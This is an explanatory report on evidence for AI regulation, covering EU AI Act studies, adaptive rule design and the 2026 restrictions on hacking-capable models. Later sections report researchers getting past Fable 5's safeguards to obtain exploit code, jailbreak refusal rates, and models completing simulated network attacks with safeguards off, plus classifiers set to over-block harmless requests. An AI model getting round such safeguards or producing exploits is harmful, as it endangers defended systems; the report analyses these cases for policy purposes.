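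Share prices also leave out most start-ups, which have no listed shares. And investors in April 2021 were judging a draft published 19 months before ChatGPT, so they had little reason to price in the duties for general-purpose models that lawmakers added later.

*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) studied one sector, medical devices, where the Act's high-risk duties will eventually apply. It compared approvals of AI medical devices, new patent filings and venture funding before and after the Act's announcement, over six years in total. Most of the data showed no sustained, statistically significant change. The exception was the OECD data, where EU and non-EU countries had different averages, but that alone doesn't show that the announcement caused the difference.

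Finding no significant change is weak evidence that nothing happened. If approvals normally vary between 40 and 60 a year, a loss of five a year would be hard to detect. The AI Act's effect is also hard to isolate, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, one month after the Commission proposed the Act. Either law could have caused a fall in approvals, and the pandemic was disrupting hospitals and regulators throughout.

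Device makers also still have time to prepare. According to *AI Act deal lands* (2026), by the industry association MedTech Europe, the May 2026 agreement on the Digital Omnibus kept medical technology under the Act's high-risk requirements, although the association had lobbied for a single set of rules. Those requirements now take effect in August 2028. The study therefore shows that device makers didn't visibly retreat when they heard the law was coming, but it provides little evidence of how they will behave when they have to pay to comply.

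### Start-ups that left Europe

*Europe's AI overregulation* (Erixon, 2026) gives two counts of AI companies that have left because of the Act. Erixon, who runs a Brussels think tank, counted 74 between the spring of 2024 and March 2026. An audience member who heard this figure asked around his own network of start-ups and reported 136 in the previous 18 months. Erixon says these companies moved their development teams as well as their legal registration.

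These numbers are much weaker evidence than the studies above, even allowing for those studies' flaws. Erixon doesn't publish a list of companies or say what counts as a departure, so nobody can check whether the companies left because of the Act. A founder may move to California for American investors, customers or engineers and still mention regulation when asked. The second tally came from someone looking for examples among people he knew, and some of his 136 companies may also be among the 74.

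The tallies also lack a comparison group. If Europe had 5,000 AI start-ups and 2 percent left every year for reasons unrelated to the Act, about 150 would leave in 18 months, more than the larger tally. To attribute departures to the Act, researchers would need to know how many companies left before it, how many moved to Europe, and whether companies with high-risk products left more often than others.

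Tomić and Dragičević find that in 2022 about 98 AI patents had a US-resident inventor and an EU applicant, while about 77 had an EU-resident inventor and a US applicant, so more inventive work flowed towards Europe. This doesn't rebut Erixon, because the figures are based on where inventors lived when the application was filed. A German engineer who had already moved to San Francisco counts as an American inventor, so the kind of move Erixon describes doesn't show up in the data. The difference in Europe's favour also shrank by more than half between 2018 and 2022.

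Erixon is right that officials can easily overlook companies that leave or never start. He also cites Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, who said that much of the engineering group's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the US because of European regulation. This claim is easier to check than an anonymous tally, since Siemens's later accounts may show where the money went. But Busch spoke in April 2026, during negotiations over the Omnibus, when German companies had good reason to stress the burden of regulation. MedTech Europe reports that industrial AI received an exemption the following month, after sustained German pressure.

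### Products that arrive late or not at all

Some AI products have reached Europeans late. In the summer of 2024, Apple said it would not bring new AI features to the EU for the time being, and Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which work with images as well as text. Both announcements came before the AI Act entered into force, though people often cite them as damage from it. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta's main concern was whether the GDPR allowed it to train models on Europeans' data.

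Surveys suggest that the problem goes beyond the largest companies. FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere*, an opinion piece, cites a survey in which nearly 60 percent of developers in the EU and the UK reported delayed launches. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the combined figure can't isolate the Act's effect. According to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 percent had not. Developers mostly blamed data handling and safety checks, which could involve several laws. Some of these features may also have been unsafe, but the survey doesn't show how many.

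Health care is a clearer case of uncertainty about the Act itself causing delay. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* reports that many providers are putting off AI scribes, which write up doctors' notes during patient visits. These tools could count as low-risk administrative software and avoid the high-risk duties. Whatever the answer turns out to be, a hospital that waits for it spends hours on typing that the tool would have saved.

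Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began on March 31, 2023, gives some idea of what losing an AI product can cost. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises a study by Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni, who compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, Italian companies with greater exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 percent. The effect is large, but it came from a sudden ban on a tool already in use. A company that gets a new model three months late can keep using its old one, so a delayed launch probably costs much less.

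### What a better study would need

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so researchers can already compare the release dates of every major model in the EU and elsewhere to see whether the European delay has grown. They would need to record the reason for each delay, or the results would again mix the effects of the AI Act with those of the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act.

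For high-risk systems, the most convincing approach would compare products that face the duties with similar products that don't, both inside and outside the EU, much as Jin and colleagues did with industries for the GDPR. Researchers could compare software that ranks job applicants, which is high-risk, with software that ranks sales leads, which normally isn't. In formula form, where each term is the change in the number of launches after the duties begin:

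effect of the Act = (EU high-risk − EU other) − (US high-risk − US other)

Suppose the EU and the US each had 100 launches of high-risk AI products and 100 launches of other AI products a year before the Act. Afterwards, high-risk launches in the EU fall by 10 a year while other launches rise by 20. In the US, they rise by 10 and 25. The estimated effect is (−10 − 20) − (10 − 25) = −15, or 15 lost launches a year. Looking only at high-risk launches in the EU would give a loss of 10, and comparing them with high-risk launches in the US would give 20. Researchers should assign products to the EU or the US by where companies sell them, not by where the companies are based.

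The Omnibus exempted industrial AI but not medical devices, which unintentionally created another useful comparison. The exemption wasn't assigned at random, since it went to the industry with stronger political support. Researchers would therefore have to check that launches in the two sectors had followed similar trends before 2026.

Launch timing could distort the results of even a careful study. The exemption for systems already on the market gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline. If 30 launches move from 2028 to 2027, and the count falls from 130 in 2027 to 70 in 2028, a researcher who compared only those two years would report a drop of almost half, although no product had disappeared. The study should therefore cover several years on both sides of the deadline.

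Investment totals also need care, because a few huge deals can dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that IT infrastructure received 65 percent of AI venture capital in Europe in 2025, but only 28 percent in EU member states alone. One group of deals accounted for most of the difference. The number of companies funded would be a steadier measure than the amount invested.

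Researchers could replace the tallies of departures by following every AI start-up registered in Europe in a given year and interviewing the founders of those that move or close. They could start now, while founders still remember their reasons and before the duties change anyone's behaviour. Two full years of data on the high-risk duties will not exist until December 2029.

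## Rules that tighten or loosen with the evidence

Legislators have to make some decisions about AI before the evidence is complete, but they can write rules that change as more comes in. They usually do this with triggers, phased start dates, expiry and review clauses, supervised trials, and duties to report what goes wrong.

### Triggers

A trigger is an observable event or test result, agreed in advance, that brings a rule into force or lifts it. Whoever writes one has to choose a measure, a threshold, someone to do the measuring, and the rule to impose or lift.

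A government worried about entry-level programming jobs might use the payroll data to decide when to run a retraining scheme. The scheme could open once employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations has lagged that in less exposed ones by 20 percent for six months, and close once the gap has stayed below 10 percent for a year. With a single threshold of 20 percent, the scheme could open and close repeatedly if the gap wavered between 19 and 21 percent, close to where it stood in June 2026.

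People who disagree about the future can still agree today on a rule with a trigger. If a scheme opens only when job losses rise, an official who expects no further losses can accept it because it would then never open, and one who expects many can accept it because it will be ready when they happen.

Rules that tighten with the evidence can restrict a safe product because of a false alarm. If a regulator tests a safe product every month and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing danger, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. Requiring two bad results in a row cuts that to under 3 percent, as long as the errors are independent, but it also leaves a real danger unrestricted for at least an extra month.

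A trigger can also come too late. One based on the number of victims takes effect only after people have been harmed, so it is useless against a permanent loss of control. Tests of what a model can do give earlier warning, but they go out of date as models improve, and a company that runs its own tests has a reason to prefer easy ones.

### Start dates, expiry dates and reviews

Phased start dates give companies time to prepare and regulators time to publish guidance. But a start date can arrive before the preparations are finished, as the EU found with its missing technical standards.

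Lawmakers can also phase in a rule by company size. They could require job-by-job bias audits from the few largest vendors of hiring software first, then from small vendors a year later. The large vendors would deal with the early confusion about how to run an audit, and if they dominate the market, most applicants would be covered from the start.

An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Supporters of an outdated rule then have to find the votes to keep it, instead of opponents having to find the votes to repeal it. In the two-period model, this lowers s, the chance that an unneeded restriction stays in force. A review clause is weaker because it only requires a report on the rule, which stays in force even if nobody reads the report.

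Expiry dates work badly when they don't match how quickly evidence accumulates. A three-year rule on campaign deepfakes could lapse before a country with four-year terms held a national election under it. An expiry after the second election would make more sense. Legislators may also renew a rule out of habit, or let a useful one lapse because they are deadlocked over something else. Letting a useful rule lapse matters most when the harm it prevents is permanent, so a safeguard against loss of control is a poor candidate for automatic expiry.

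### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product for a limited time while a regulator supervises and advises. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, following a proposal modelled on clinical trials. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, lists 19 EU countries with sandboxes for financial technology by 2024. The AI Act, as adopted that year, required every member state to set one up for AI by August 2026, with priority for start-ups and small companies.

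A vendor of hiring software, for example, could run its tool alongside human recruiters at a few employers. The regulator could then check whether pooled results hide bias in particular jobs and use the findings in its guidance to other vendors. Rare harms would probably still go undetected, as in Gans's model.

There is little research on whether sandboxes work. Ahern cites studies in which countries that introduced financial sandboxes also attracted more venture investment in that field. This is only a correlation, as a government may well open a sandbox because its financial start-ups are already booming. Reports on whether sandboxes increased competition are mixed. Sandboxes also take a lot of a regulator's staff time and directly help only the companies admitted to them. An advice centre may help far more small companies for the same money.

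The EU's AI sandbox offers companies less than some financial sandboxes do. Ahern points out that the AI Act's rules still apply during the trial, and that finishing it doesn't give a company a legal presumption that its product complies. A company gets that presumption by following the official technical standards. A vendor may therefore prefer to wait for the standards, especially if it worries about showing confidential work to the authority that might later fine it. Until the standards are available, though, a sandbox may be the best source of advice.

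Regulators running separate national sandboxes could also reach different answers. If one accepted a pooled bias test and another insisted on testing each job, vendors could apply to the more lenient one. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage" and wants the European Commission and the board of national regulators to coordinate the schemes.

That is part of the larger difficulty of sharing what one authority learns with all the others. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act should at first serve mainly as a framework for learning which measures work. They cite Ireland, where ten agencies and departments enforce the product laws that the Act builds on and nine other bodies protect fundamental rights. If a hospital regulator discovers that one kind of human oversight fails, nothing guarantees that the body that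 oversees AI hiring tools will hear about it. Lewis and colleagues suggest using the EU's existing open-data practices to share such lessons.

They also note that large multinationals supply most of the people who write technical standards, because small companies and charities can't spare the staff. Regulators may therefore learn more through standards about the problems of big vendors than about those of rejected applicants.

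### Reporting what goes wrong

Governments can require companies to tell an authority when their AI causes serious harm or nearly does. These incident reports can supply the figures needed for triggers and reviews. The EU already imposes such a duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

Raw incident counts are easy to misread. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports one year and 120 the next. If companies reported 20 percent of incidents in the first year and 30 percent in the second, the true numbers were 200 and 400. If the number of AI products also doubled, the average product was as dangerous as before, even though reports tripled. A company that looks hard for problems will also report more of them than one that doesn't.

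Esmer and Ozel's November article, *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026), responds to the debate in Washington over whether to slow AI development. They argue for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Without standard definitions, nobody can add up reports from different companies, and without outside checks, a company that reports carefully looks worse than one that doesn't. Better figures on harm would help more with hiring tools and deepfakes than with loss of control, where waiting for the first serious incident might be too late.

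Others want to rely almost entirely on observation. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by a chartered engineer writing as prof serious, warns that rules for speculative harms can protect established companies and block the experiments people need to understand the risk. The proposed alternative is to invest in detecting harm early and intervening quickly. This is good advice where intervention is still possible, but it fails for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

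### April: a head start for defenders

In 2026, companies and the US government restricted several AI models because of their hacking ability, and some of the results were visible by December.

| Model | Who restricted it | Start | Easing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April | June 9, when Anthropic released a similar model with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | June 12 | June 26 for some US users of Mythos 5; July 1 for all users of Fable 5 |
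| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | June 26 | July 8, when the government reportedly cleared a broad launch |

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and agencies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their own systems first. There was good evidence for some caution. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. But Anthropic had not published a threshold for hacking ability, and its July policy still has none, so outsiders couldn't tell what test result would lead it to impose or lift such a restriction.

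The head start was short. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that by May an OpenAI model had become the second to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations. Defenders outside Glasswing did not have Mythos Preview in the meantime, and nobody has published an estimate of how much that harmed them.

On June 9, Anthropic replaced the limit on who could use such a model with a limit on what they could do with it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests. It deliberately set these to block many requests that were probably harmless.

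A hypothetical example shows how many harmless requests such a margin can block. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 percent of them while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the rest. Per million requests, it stops 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. For every two million requests, a stricter setting that catches 99.5 percent but wrongly blocks 3 percent would stop one more harmful request and about 40,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if the extra harmful request would have shut down a hospital, but not if it would have defaced a website.

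### June 12: the order to Anthropic

Meanwhile, in the US, President Trump first delayed an executive order on advanced AI, saying it might threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The June 2 version asked developers to voluntarily submit their models for 30 days of testing before release. The period was reportedly cut from 90 days after companies lobbied against it. The order also stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

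Lawyers criticised the order for different reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it had most of what a workable system needs but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and was designed to avoid ordinary rulemaking.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls this the first time the US has enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

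The public evidence behind the order looks thin. Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

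Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept almost nothing from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government hasn't published a rebuttal. Just Security also found it unclear why the order singled out Anthropic's models.

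In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about weaknesses in its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. The testing and warnings could be valuable for future models, although Anthropic had already been working with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years.

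Fable 5's users had the model for three days before losing it for nearly three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the order also cut off security teams in allied countries. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it only days later. Users still had Anthropic's other models, and nobody seems to have measured how much work the suspension delayed.

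The Commerce Department lifted the restriction in two steps. On June 26, Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed listed partners to use Mythos 5, writing in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press that "appropriate safeguards are in place". On June 30 the department lifted its controls, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce. Without a public test for "appropriate", other developers can't learn from this case how to avoid such an order or get one lifted.

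### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, but only for a small group of partners. It said the government had asked for the limit. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". The paper also cites an *Axios* report that the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

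The delay lasted 12 days, which is short for a safety review. But the government hasn't disclosed what evidence prompted its request, what it learned during the delay, or what convinced it to agree, so there is too little on record to judge whether the limit was worthwhile.

The voluntary framework the June order called for was reportedly complete by early August, but the administration kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether a participating developer could share a model with other governments. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* had already questioned what developers would gain from volunteering.

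The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner works, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The free-market R Street Institute similarly calls the June 12 order the compulsory approval that the executive order had ruled out, with even less process. The two groups want different things from government, which makes their shared criticism somewhat more credible.

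### A trigger written in advance

OpenAI restricted its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, under a rule it had already published. The company's "Critical" threshold covers a model that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August, OpenAI said Astra had performed well enough in preliminary tests that it couldn't rule out this level, and it stepped up its testing of safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported on September 1 that OpenAI would limit the model's release. In one internal test, Astra had found and exploited two unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

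This is much closer to a proper trigger than the June restrictions were. The threshold existed before the model did, and acting when the company "cannot rule out" danger is a sensible response to an unclear test result. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the previous model. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when its safeguards were good enough, so the public still had to trust the company until someone else could check.

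The outside check took place in December on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network that the AI Security Institute had built with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The table gives the results from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
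| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute said these results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The results don't show what an ordinary user could do, because the institute switched off the models' hacking safeguards. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

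The results show a problem with using such tests as triggers. The institute spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer. The success rate rose from zero to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so a rule that took effect when a model solved the hardest range would have given no warning. A better trigger would measure partial progress, such as how far into the network a model gets, and start preparations before a model reaches the end.

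The government had held back GPT-5.6 in June, and the model's Sol version failed every attempt at this test. A model that can't break into a well-defended company may still be dangerous to a badly defended one, so these failures don't prove the request was a mistake.

### What happened to attacks and repairs

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

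Three weeks earlier, officials had given a slightly different account. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that companies were finding and fixing flaws faster than ever, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both accounts can be true, because AI was uncovering many new flaws while attackers were mostly using old ones.

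The head of the cyber centre said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. These figures leave out unfixed flaws, so they don't show whether repairs are keeping up with discoveries. Companies with large security teams seem best placed to benefit from early access to a model like Mythos, while a small company that hasn't installed last year's updates gains little from it.

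### Did the limits buy time?

The case for the early limits is that defenders had some of the best tools before attackers did, and used them to repair important software. British officials noticed a rise in attacks from September, months after the first restriction in April. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, attackers might have used it during those months too.

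This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Attackers in the autumn relied on old weaknesses and, in part, on open models that these restrictions didn't cover, so some of the delay would have happened anyway. To measure the benefit, researchers could compare software whose makers had early access with similar software whose makers didn't, and count how many serious flaws attackers exploited in each. They would have to adjust for the better security teams that Glasswing's partners already had.

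Critics of the limits see the year mainly as an example of regulatory uncertainty. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had bet on light regulation and that some companies now want the previous administration's rules back. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports concern among developers and their customers. *Axios* saw a warning to customers abroad not to build their future on American AI. Chatham House thinks the reversals hurt security as well as investors, because allied governments need access to powerful models to prepare for a shared crisis.

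These are reports of worry, and nobody has yet counted cancelled contracts or postponed products. But the worry is understandable. A bank that had moved its coding to Fable 5 on June 10 would have lost the model two days later, with no reason given and no return date. Even if the bank agreed with Washington about the danger, it might keep a second supplier next time or delay the move.

The two readings mostly concern different restrictions. Anthropic set its April limit before general release, so no customer lost a product it was already using, and the company explained who would get access and why. The June 12 order removed a product overnight. Someone can consistently approve of the April limit and object to the June order.

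### What a written rule would have changed

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, use "regulatory debt" to mean the problems caused by governing new technology with laws written for other purposes. June 12 is a good example. Commerce applied export law, which is meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to an online service that couldn't check nationality, so Americans lost access too. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to rebuild the rules and create an expert agency. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's similar complaint that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it.

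A written standard would need a way to judge how serious a hole in a model's safeguards is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting one. The current proposal scores four things: how much more the hole lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, the June case would score very low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. But developers shouldn't be the only ones to score holes in their own products, so the scoring would also need the independent checking that Esmer and Ozel propose for harms.

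The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and court review. An expiry clause would fit that power well. With a seven-day limit, the June order would have ended on June 19 unless the government had shown a judge its evidence. The judge could examine secret evidence in private. Seven days might be too short to investigate a complicated model, so the law would have to allow extensions, but routine extensions would bring back much of the uncertainty.
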